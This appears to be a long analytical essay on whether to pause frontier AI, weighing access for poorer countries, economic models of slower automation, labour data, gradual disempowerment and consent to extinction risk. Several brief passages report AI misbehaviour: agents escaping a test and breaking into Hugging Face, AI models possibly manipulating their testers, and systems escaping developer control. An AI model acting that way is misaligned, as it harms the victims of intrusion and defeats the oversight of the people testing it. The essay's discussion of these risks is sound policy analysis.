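People who object to a pause on behalf of poor countries often treat two losses as one: losing or delaying what future frontier systems would make possible, such as the cure in the example, and losing wider access to systems that already exist. A frontier pause need not cause the second loss. Even the strict treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep using existing AI.

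Existing AI still has plenty of room to spread. According to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report from the United Nations Development Programme, AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. Those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so about one person in eight there uses AI, compared with about one in four elsewhere. In some high-income economies, two in three people use AI tools, while in many low-income countries the share is still close to 5%.

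A low-income country that raised that share from 5% to 50% with today's systems could easily gain more over the next few years than it would from a better model that hardly anyone there could use. The obstacles are mostly local. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that many governments are too deep in debt to afford costly industrial policies for AI. Grigorian argues that adoption is the opportunity within reach, and that it depends on better governance and on conditions that let businesses use the technology. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) also considers factors beyond AI's technical capabilities to explain why people in the Global South (loosely, the world's poorer regions) do or don't adopt it.

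Estimates of what developing countries would gain from AI vary. The World Bank's World Development Report for 2026 is about AI, and China's *People's Daily* summed up its message by calling AI a potential "catch-up accelerator" for these countries. UNDP warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that without strong policies, AI could widen the gaps between countries in incomes, human capabilities and the quality of government, because they start from such unequal positions. Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, began a presentation of the findings with a caution about all such forecasts, citing Thomas Edison's confidence that films would replace books and that schools would teach everything by video.

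The two losses aren't entirely separate. Today's AI becomes cheaper partly because researchers find more efficient ways to build and run it. The treaty would outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence, and much research on efficiency also does that. A ban that broad could keep existing systems expensive for the people least able to pay. But a halt would also free the chips that companies now use to train larger models, and they could use some of these to serve more customers. Which effect is larger depends on how the pause is written, so a government that cared about poor countries would want to exempt work that only makes existing capabilities cheaper.

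### Sharing the danger but not the gains

The fairness argument for a pause starts from the same inequality. A launch that killed everyone would kill people in Malawi as surely as people in California, but the benefits of a successful launch might go mainly to California. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), which discusses AI risks in general, states that African countries share these risks and that some fall disproportionately on less developed countries.

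In the earlier case, a successful launch adds only 20 years to the 40 that people can already expect. At a 20% risk, launching today is a good bet for someone certain to benefit, but it lowers life expectancy to 36 years for someone with only a one-in-four chance of benefiting. A person needs at least an even chance of sharing in the gains before launching now is better than never launching. As with the cure, enormous life extension would change the result. If a successful launch offered 1,400 years, a chance of less than 1% would be enough.

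Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, explain how AI could exclude people without anyone intending it. They expect AI systems to make more of the decisions about credit, insurance, supply chains and public programmes. These systems can only use what they can measure and verify. They can easily assess an office worker with a payslip and a credit history, but a street trader who keeps no records is almost invisible to them. When a lender refuses her a loan, she makes fewer recorded transactions, which makes the next refusal more likely, so she could lose access to markets long before a machine could do her work.

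They describe three possible futures. In the best, expert medical advice, teaching and planning become so cheap that it no longer matters where someone was born. In the worst, rich regions stop needing poor people's labour, markets or cooperation. They contrast this with colonialism, which was brutal but left the people it exploited some leverage because it depended on them. They think the most likely future lies in between and resembles the present with deeper inequality. Well-connected elites in poor countries would do well, while the poorest people would slowly be left out.

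Lechuga López and Lara argue from mechanisms and don't estimate how many people would be affected. The history of HIV treatment supports part of their argument, since a drug that could have cost $300 was priced at $10,000, more than poor patients could afford. It also gives some reason for hope, because governments and campaigners eventually expanded treatment even though the patients had little economic power. If superintelligence made the world many times richer, sharing a small fraction of the gains would greatly improve poor people's lives at little cost to anyone else.

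A pause would not by itself make the gains fairer. During a two-year halt, governments could agree on how to share new medicines or do nothing, as rich countries largely did in the first years of HIV treatment. Someone who supports a pause for the sake of the poor therefore has a reason to make such an agreement a condition for ending it, though this would also let any government in the talks prolong the delay.

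### What poorer countries ask for

Poorer countries have had little influence on the debate so far. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that the vast majority of states are not directly involved in international discussions of AI governance. It cites equity as a reason to include them, but suggests that effectiveness may be a stronger one, since developers could move to countries outside a partial regime. A lasting pause would need the cooperation of many governments that nobody has yet consulted.

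When governments do get a hearing, they have mostly asked for access to AI. India hosted the latest in a series of summits that began with AI safety, and it shifted the emphasis to AI's impact and to distributing its benefits among nations. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts explain that India isn't yet advancing the frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern. Asking for access doesn't mean opposing a pause, since a country that builds no frontier models gives up no lead by agreeing to one and can keep spreading existing models.

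BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, took a similar position at its summit in New Delhi in September 2026. Its declaration called for access, safety and cooperation, especially for the Global South, but did not call for restraint on frontier development. The Indian journalist MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, called this a missed opportunity, coming just as the heads of the leading American companies were themselves asking to slow down.

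MK doubts the more extreme predictions of extinction and bases the case for a pause on things that have already happened, such as AI agents breaking into the systems of real organisations. MK thinks India should insist that countries without frontier developers be heard before the upheaval reaches them. The pause would be temporary and verifiable, with independent evaluators working inside the companies and governments agreeing on levels of capability that trigger more testing or a halt. This is close to Amodei's plan for pacing, but it would also give countries without frontier developers a say.

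MK adds that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that rules triggered by the amount of computing power shut out developers in poor countries and leave those countries dependent on services from rich ones, which it calls "enforced technological underdevelopment". People there meanwhile face dangers that such rules don't address, including automated over-policing, exclusion by biometric systems, and imported AI that helps governments suppress dissent.

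The objection is strong against the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Its cap on training would forbid a laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka from matching the training run behind DeepSeek-R1, which Chinese developers had completed by January 2025. Few such laboratories could afford that run now, but many might during a thirty-year moratorium. The objection is much weaker against Amodei's rules, which apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A treaty could also answer it by guaranteeing every country the use of existing models on equal terms, which would reduce the leading countries' advantage and require no new frontier training.

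## Adaptation: time for workers, institutions and democracies

Even if AI posed no risk of extinction, a slow transition to advanced AI could be better than a fast one. Suppose AI will eventually do most of the work of translators. If that takes twenty years, a fifty-year-old translator can keep working until she retires, and younger people can choose other careers. If it takes two years, she loses her income at an age when retraining seldom pays, although the economy ends up with the same technology. This matters for fairness because she bears a loss so that others can gain. It also matters for flourishing if a society in upheaval makes worse decisions about what to do with AI.

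In the three models below, economists examine how much more slowly businesses should adopt a technology. The speed of adoption can differ a great deal from the speed at which developers improve the technology.

### Learning about harms before it is too late to go back

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy. They call the discovery of such uses a disaster. A sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. For example, secondary schools might not be able to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

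Waiting helps because time brings evidence. In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to appear. After twenty quiet years the chance falls to about 8%, and after forty to about 3%. A sector should switch once

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck

where *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss if stuck is the value of everything the sector would have produced with the old technology, minus what it would produce with the new one after subtracting the harm.

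Sectors where the harm would be small therefore switch first. The best time to take for full adoption is about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Slower adoption is better when growth is faster, partly because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison, much as in Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste*.

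Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social network can profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use at a different rate in each sector. A government that can't do that could temporarily ban it in the most dangerous sectors and allow it in the others.

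The 40-year figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The example starts with a new technology no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If it were already 50% more productive, then under the same formula the safest sectors would switch at once and the most dangerous after about 29 years. The model also assumes that people learn about harms equally fast whether or not they use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, trying chatbots in a few schools would be better than keeping them out of all schools.

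### Workers who cannot move or borrow

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model automation that makes everyone better off in the long run but hurts some workers during the transition. They fit the model to routine jobs in the United States, which machines and software can most easily take over. Only about 2.7% of the affected workers move to an unaffected occupation each year, so half would still be in the same kind of job after 26 years. In the model, these workers' incomes fall by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and don't recover until 2025.

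Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on automation would have been 7.5 to 10% from 1985 to 1995, phased out afterwards. It would have turned a welfare loss of 1 to 3% for these workers into a gain of up to 1%. Paying them directly would be better still, but the government would have to identify them, which is hard. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar of income Americans lost to foreign competition, the programme meant to compensate them paid out less than one extra cent. Workers wouldn't have to prove why they are poor to benefit from a tax on automation, because it raises wages in the affected jobs.

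Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that even a government that doesn't care about inequality has a reason to slow automation. Displaced workers can expect their incomes to recover eventually and would like to borrow until then, but lenders often refuse them. Companies automate too soon because they weigh costs now against later profits at the market interest rate, ignoring that these workers need money most in the first few years.

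Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the best policy lengthens the time needed to complete half of the automation from 16 years to 22. The tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers whose jobs are automated gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, but an earlier draft (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) put it at 4%, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Giving the automated workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker.

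Both models assume that displaced workers can find other work. That was true when machines took over routine work, and it may be true of AI for some years. If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, switching jobs would not help, and a tax that was phased out after two decades would leave workers as badly off as before.

### What has happened to jobs

So far, any effects of AI on employment appear to be modest and concentrated among the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, relative to less exposed ones. Pay had changed much less.

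They updated the study in August 2026. According to a Chinese summary, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), the gap on a simpler measure grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mainly because companies hired fewer young people. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The researchers warn that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Part of it opened before generative AI was widespread, and it shrinks when they account for education.

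*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after including those who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. Unemployment might not rise significantly if AI reduced entry-level programming jobs, since a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer may now work in a shop.

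SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion. The 3% doesn't include jobs that employers never advertised, because workers can't report losing them.

These figures suggest that the people most affected are those trying to start a career, and rewarding employers for keeping their existing staff would do little for them. The figures don't show an emergency that only a halt could stop. The Chinese article also describes a slower problem. AI is taking over the searching, drafting and spreadsheet work through which beginners used to develop judgment, so companies could be short of experienced people in ten years.

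### Institutions on a slower clock

In June 2026, three months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, as long as Congress can take to pass a law, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei worried that even the new proposals of 2026 were at least a year behind the technology.

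The record mostly supports this. In 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT, California passed a law requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety procedures. In September 2026, Parekh described governments' response worldwide as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

Courts have been no faster. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Butterick, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them, helped start the first in 2022. In September 2026 the US government was still filing arguments about whether such training is legal. Schools can react quickly without knowing what to do. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release and lifted the ban four months later.

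Some of this slowness is deliberate, because courts are meant to hear both sides and legislatures to consult the public, which takes time. Speeding them up to match AI would sacrifice some of their value. Acting too early also has risks. Amodei says that when Anthropic wrote fixed safety requirements in advance, those that hardly mattered could take most of the effort, while the biggest risks turned out to be ones nobody had listed. Time is therefore most useful to lawmakers once they can see what a system does.

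In June, Amodei proposed paying people the difference between their old and new salaries when they have to take a lower-paid job, giving tax breaks to employers who avoid layoffs, and providing long-term income support if demand for labour falls permanently. These proposals for workers did not include slowing AI itself. He presents them partly as ways to give society time to work out what people will do with their lives.

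### From slower change to a frontier pause

None of the three models directly supports a frontier pause. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society limits its use of a new technology that keeps improving at full speed, whereas a frontier pause would halt improvement but let use continue. If AI is behind the growing gap in young people's employment, companies could keep installing the systems responsible throughout the pause.

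Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit from slower technological progress in either of the American cases they studied, automation and competition from Chinese imports, even with no tax in place. A modest tax discourages only the automation that was barely worth doing and raises money for the government to share out, whereas slower progress makes every machine less productive, including the most useful ones, and raises no money. With the best tax in place, faster progress always increases welfare in their model, because the government can raise the tax whenever change becomes too fast.

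This is a strong argument against pausing the frontier just to protect jobs. It depends on the government passing the tax, and Beraja and Zorzi note that the American tax system favours automation. But a binding pause would also need legislation, and probably a treaty. Some other tools need no new law. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's plan lets the industry shape its own regulation, and relays Lina Khan's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to head, could enforce existing rules against AI companies much more aggressively.

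A short pause would also give people very little time compared with how slowly they adapt. The next table applies Lehr and Restrepo's rate of changing occupation, and Acemoglu and Lensman's rate of learning, to the five options:

| Option | Extra time | Displaced workers who have changed occupation | Remaining chance that a disaster is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | none | 0% | 20% |
| Pacing | 6 months | 1% | 20% |
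| Pause | 2 years | 5% | 18% |
| Conditional moratorium | 30 years | 56% | 5% |
| Permanent relinquishment | unlimited | nearly all, eventually | close to 0% |

The last column is based on the optimistic assumption that people can use a pause to learn about the dangers of future systems by watching today's. Legislatures can do more in two years than workers can, but they may waste the time. Congress had almost four years of warning after ChatGPT appeared but passed no general law on frontier AI. Removing the pressure of new models might make Congress even slower, unless it had already agreed which issues it had to settle before development resumed.

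### Does society set the pace anyway?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will be determined by how quickly people and organisations change. For instance, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Two of the three had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

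They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time". But they object that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics assume capabilities decide everything, which makes slowing capabilities look like the main defence. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient. If they are right, a two-year frontier pause would do little to protect workers, because businesses would still be adopting existing systems. For the same reason, it would delay fewer of AI's benefits than the pause's opponents fear.

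People who expect AI research to accelerate itself reply that institutions would then have no time to set the pace. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compares the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The article also reports Anthropic's June 2026 warning that AI may be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. If so, several generations of AI could arrive while a ministry drafts a single regulation. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote on open-ended research questions, though they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

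The two sides may be right about different effects. AI changes how nurses work only after a hospital decides to use it, but an AI cyberattack can harm the hospital whether or not it uses AI. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, slower adoption by the victim could not have delayed the harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to slow down so that society had time "to harden". Cyberattacks are a better argument for a frontier pause than jobs are, because new capabilities can create the danger before anyone has adapted.

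Slow organisations don't always protect their workers either. Amodei notes that teams of a few people are already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. An insurance company that takes ten years to reorganise could lose its customers to a competitor that never hired many people.

### When nobody needs people's work

Taxes and income support can replace lost wages, but not the influence people have because others need their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future through this loss of influence, without any AI system trying to take over.

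They start from the claim that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because both depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumers, who mostly live on those wages, account for about 70% of spending, so companies make what people want. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so rulers have a reason to educate and share power with them. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

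If AI did this work instead, those reasons would weaken together. Companies would replace staff to keep up with competitors, and armies would automate to keep up with rivals. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might become like some oil states, which depend little on their citizens and listen to them less. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against any law to reverse the change. People might stay rich for a time while losing influence, but in the worst case they could eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food.

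Kulveit and colleagues also explain why income support could make this worse. A government needs its citizens' cooperation when they fund it, but if it supports them instead, they depend on its goodwill and it can threaten to stop the payments. Income support would solve the economic problem by making people rely even more on the political system, just as that system had less reason to serve them.

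Influence may not depend so closely on work. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Norway has relied partly on oil income for decades and remains thoroughly democratic. But it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff the army and government offices. No country has yet had a government that needed almost nobody's work, so we don't know whether voting rights would survive under one.

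If a frontier pause began before AI could replace most workers, it could help in a way that a tax on automation could not. People could still strike, refuse to enforce unjust orders and withhold taxes, and they could use that power to secure rights that would outlast it. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up the economic benefits may fall behind those that don't, and they say nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing disempowerment altogether. A moratorium would preserve people's bargaining power for as long as it kept AI unable to replace most workers, but a two-year pause would only delay the loss by two years unless legislatures secured those rights in the meantime.

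## Rights: imposing extinction risk without consent

A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her, even if the operation cures her. Some opponents of frontier AI have a similar complaint about the companies that build it. They hold that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without asking them, even if the gamble is a good one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their consent or an adequate justification.
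2. Frontier developers are exposing everyone on Earth to such a risk.
3. They have neither asked those people nor given an adequate justification.
4. They should therefore stop until they have done one or the other, or until the risk is no longer serious.

This conclusion fits a conditional moratorium much better than a fixed-length pause. In the shared example, a two-year pause would lower the risk at launch from 20% to about 16%, which is still serious. If nobody had asked for the public's consent by then, the objection would be almost as strong as before.

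### A taxi at a rising bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Bostrom's critic Häggström (2025) uses a taxi ride as an analogy. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and you would of course refuse.

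Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5, and notes three differences. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the potential gains and losses are both far greater, and the driver at least asked the passengers. He thinks all three call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. It is doubtful that the second does, because superintelligence might offer centuries of life instead of five minutes. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, the jump might be worth the risk, but the driver should still ask first.

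The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for imposing extinction risk without consent. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees a parallel in the GPT-4 technical report, where OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that the risks needed more research.

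Today's models may carry only a tiny risk of extinction, so the argument applies most directly to the last steps before superintelligence. But developers can't wait until release to ask for consent. As Häggström points out, staff have to run a model inside the company to test it, and a dangerous enough model could manipulate the testers.

### Why driving is allowed

Taken literally, a ban on imposing any risk without consent would make ordinary life impossible. Drivers put pedestrians in slight danger without asking them, and people who cook with gas in a block of flats do the same to their neighbours. Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter, and would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal crash. The chance that crossing a street will set off a global catastrophe is probably greater than that, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First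 World War. The first premise therefore needs a principle that permits driving but forbids playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

Perhaps people have a claim only against high risks, a possibility the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson considers in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). Road traffic, which kills about 1.2 million people a year, or one person in 7,000, gives a rough standard for what counts as high. A 20% launch risk equals more than 1,300 years of that exposure, so it is high on almost any view. In the shared example, the risk after a thirty-year moratorium would be 1%, equal to about 67 years of road traffic. Someone who accepts the risk of a lifetime near cars might accept that launch too, unless they think it also matters that extinction, unlike a crash, leaves no survivors.

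A risk threshold also has to account for repeated launches. Häggström warns that if a given risk is tolerable for one new model, every company can claim the same allowance for every later model. If each release carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after about 70 releases.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asks why people shouldn't be free to harm others if they compensate them. Part of his answer is that people would fear some harms even if they knew that payment would follow. He also points out that no payment can make up for some injuries. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Compensation may be unrealistic even for lesser disasters. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five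 AI companies, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, because most people both create the danger and benefit from the roads. Building superintelligence does much worse. A farmer in Niger would face the same risk of extinction as an engineer in San Francisco, but she imposes no such risk on him and may wait much longer for the benefits. Developers could partly meet this objection without a vote by making a legally enforceable commitment to share the gains.

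### The surgeon and the ward

The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can hear the odds and refuse, whereas a developer would be choosing for everyone. Surgeons operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will otherwise die, because they can presume she would agree. That exception doesn't apply here, because most people are able to give or refuse consent and governments could ask them.

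Bostrom's analogy is about whether the operation is worth having, and he does not claim that it shows who may order it. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* calls the omission of that second question "shockingly elitist". That seems too strong a criticism of Bostrom's paper, which sets policy aside, but it would be fair to anyone who used the analogy to defend a launch.

A closer comparison might be a hospital ward where ten patients have the same fatal disease at different stages. The only treatment is a gas that fills the whole ward and either cures all ten or kills them all. Patients with weeks to live want it today, while those with years left want the doctors to improve it first. Whatever the doctors do, some patients will live or die by a decision they opposed. The surgery analogy leaves out the patients who would refuse the gas, and a simple demand for consent can overlook those who are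 desperate for it.

### Patients who never agreed to wait

People who die during a pause didn't consent to the pause either. Their deaths can't be blamed on disease alone, because a government that bans a cure actively intervenes, as Barnett's gunman does.

Whether blocking a rescue wrongs the people who need it depends on what the rescue would do to others. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide when she finds someone trapped on the only road. Foot thinks the driver must not run that person over, even to save five. If so, a police officer who stops the car does not wrong the five, since they had no claim to a rescue that killed somebody else. Likewise, patients have a strong claim that governments should not block a safe treatment, but a much weaker claim to one that developers can produce only by endangering everyone.

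This reply defends only a narrow pause. It would not excuse a government that also halted ordinary drug research or took existing AI away from hospitals. Nozick argues that a society may forbid people with epilepsy to drive for the sake of others' safety, but then owes them compensation for what they lose. By the same reasoning, the people a pause makes safer would owe something to the patients who lose by it, perhaps a large increase in funding for other medical research.

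Few people think the difference between causing and allowing deaths outweighs any number of lives. Barnett's break-even figure of 0.75 percentage points a year, which supports a pause of about ten years in the shared example, counts both kinds of death equally. If a death that a launch causes counts twice as much as one that a pause fails to prevent, the break-even figure falls to about 0.37 points and the pause lengthens to 17 years. If it counts ten times as much, the pause lengthens to 33 years. These numbers therefore support a two-year pause even without the distinction, but the case for a moratorium lasting decades depends heavily on it, at least if only people now alive count.

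### What a majority can agree to

Patients can refuse medical treatment, but Häggström doesn't want to give everyone on Earth a veto, because a single objector could then block any project that affected many people. He thinks such a rule would have prevented the technological progress that made the world rich. He also cites Hansson's view that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

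Häggström asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!* he says at least a solid majority of the world's population would have to consent.

If 60% of the world's people agreed to a launch, it would still endanger more than three billion who had not. Many of them would be children, since about three people in ten are under 18. If the right not to be put in danger belongs to each person, other people can't waive it for her, just as nine patients can't sign a consent form for a tenth.

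A majority vote is not consent in the medical sense, but it could be part of an adequate justification. Democracies build motorways and nuclear power stations over people's objections, but the objectors have had a say and can vote for a different government at the next election. If launching a frontier AI system caused human extinction, there would be no next election. Democracies also limit what a majority may do to a minority. A vote would do much more to justify a launch if the risk of extinction were already low.

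The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban that would be lifted only with both scientific consensus and public support, so a majority could not vote to take a risk that most scientists considered serious. The drawback is that the patients who most want an early launch would have to persuade scientists as well as voters.

### When everyone stands to gain

Defenders of an early launch could also argue that the gamble is in each person's interest, whether or not she has agreed to it. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) provides a basis for this argument. Contractualists hold that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it. Frick argues that each person's objection to a risky action should depend on her prospects before the outcome is known.

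In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die if the doctors choose it. Frick thinks it is permissible to choose the second because it gives every child better prospects.

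Frick's view does not allow every policy that improves people's prospects. He rejects picking people by lottery for lethal medical experiments, even if the resulting cures would make everyone safer on average, because the doctors could not justify the experiment to the person picked. This helps explain why randomly killing one person in five seems worse than a launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone, since the launch never singles anyone out.

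Suppose a successful launch would give everyone another 1,400 years of life. Launching today would then be better for almost everyone than never launching, but it would not be better for everyone than launching later. With the death rates by age used earlier, the expected years of remaining life are roughly:

| Age today | Launch now | Launch after a two-year pause | Launch after thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
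| 20 | 1,120 | 1,170 | 1,370 |
| 80 | 1,120 | 1,070 | 13 |

A two-year pause gives the 20-year-old about 50 more years and takes about 50 from the 80-year-old, so neither person's preferred launch date is better for both. A contractualist, who starts from what each person could reject, would have to compare their objections, which here are almost equally strong. But the 80-year-old would lose nearly everything under a thirty-year moratorium, while the 20-year-old would lose less than a fifth of what she could have had under an immediate launch. If superintelligence would extend life this much, contractualism may oppose a long delay.

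The argument fails for people who would get little from a launch. A signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. Someone who expected only the risks could reject a launch on Frick's view too. Even when a launch is a good bet for someone, that doesn't mean they have accepted it. The surgeon in the opening example also acted in her patient's interest, but without consent.

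### What people say when asked

The signatories of the Statement include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The Statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority would be enough, or who would measure it.

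*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted just before the launch. According to Hardin, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, since someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

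In a 2026 poll, Politico asked people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain whether AI has gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks, or whether developers should build more powerful models for the benefits. Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani news site, reports that 45% to 51% chose slowing down, depending on the country, and 31% to 40% chose building more powerful models. In every country, a majority rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as at least moderate.

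Other American polls show how much the wording matters. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents held that view in October, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and an outright ban preferred standards by 66% to 21%. Many people who think AI is moving too fast evidently don't want to prohibit it.

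Surveys covering more of the world show more favourable attitudes to AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 rich and poor countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their main worries for the next five years. These results suggest that worry in rich countries is a poor guide to what the rest of humanity would choose. They don't contradict the demand for a slowdown, since someone can like today's chatbots and still dread superintelligence.

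None of these pollsters asked people whether they would accept a stated chance of extinction in return for stated benefits, which consent would require. The implications of the answers also depend on who needs permission. In the Politico poll, no country had a majority in favor of more powerful models, so developers lack approval to continue if they need a majority. But support for slowing down never exceeded 51%, so a pause would also fail Häggström's test of a solid majority. The consent argument assumes that people need permission to create the danger but not to stop others from creating it. That is reasonable if a launch is more like jumping the bridge than carrying on down the road, but Barnett would dispute it.

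### Asking a court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The case rests on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

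- recursive self-improvement
- developing superintelligence, or AI that matches people in most kinds of thinking
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. Public nuisance is probably the nearest legal equivalent of the argument about imposed risk, but it depends more on whether the danger is justified than on whether anyone agreed to it.

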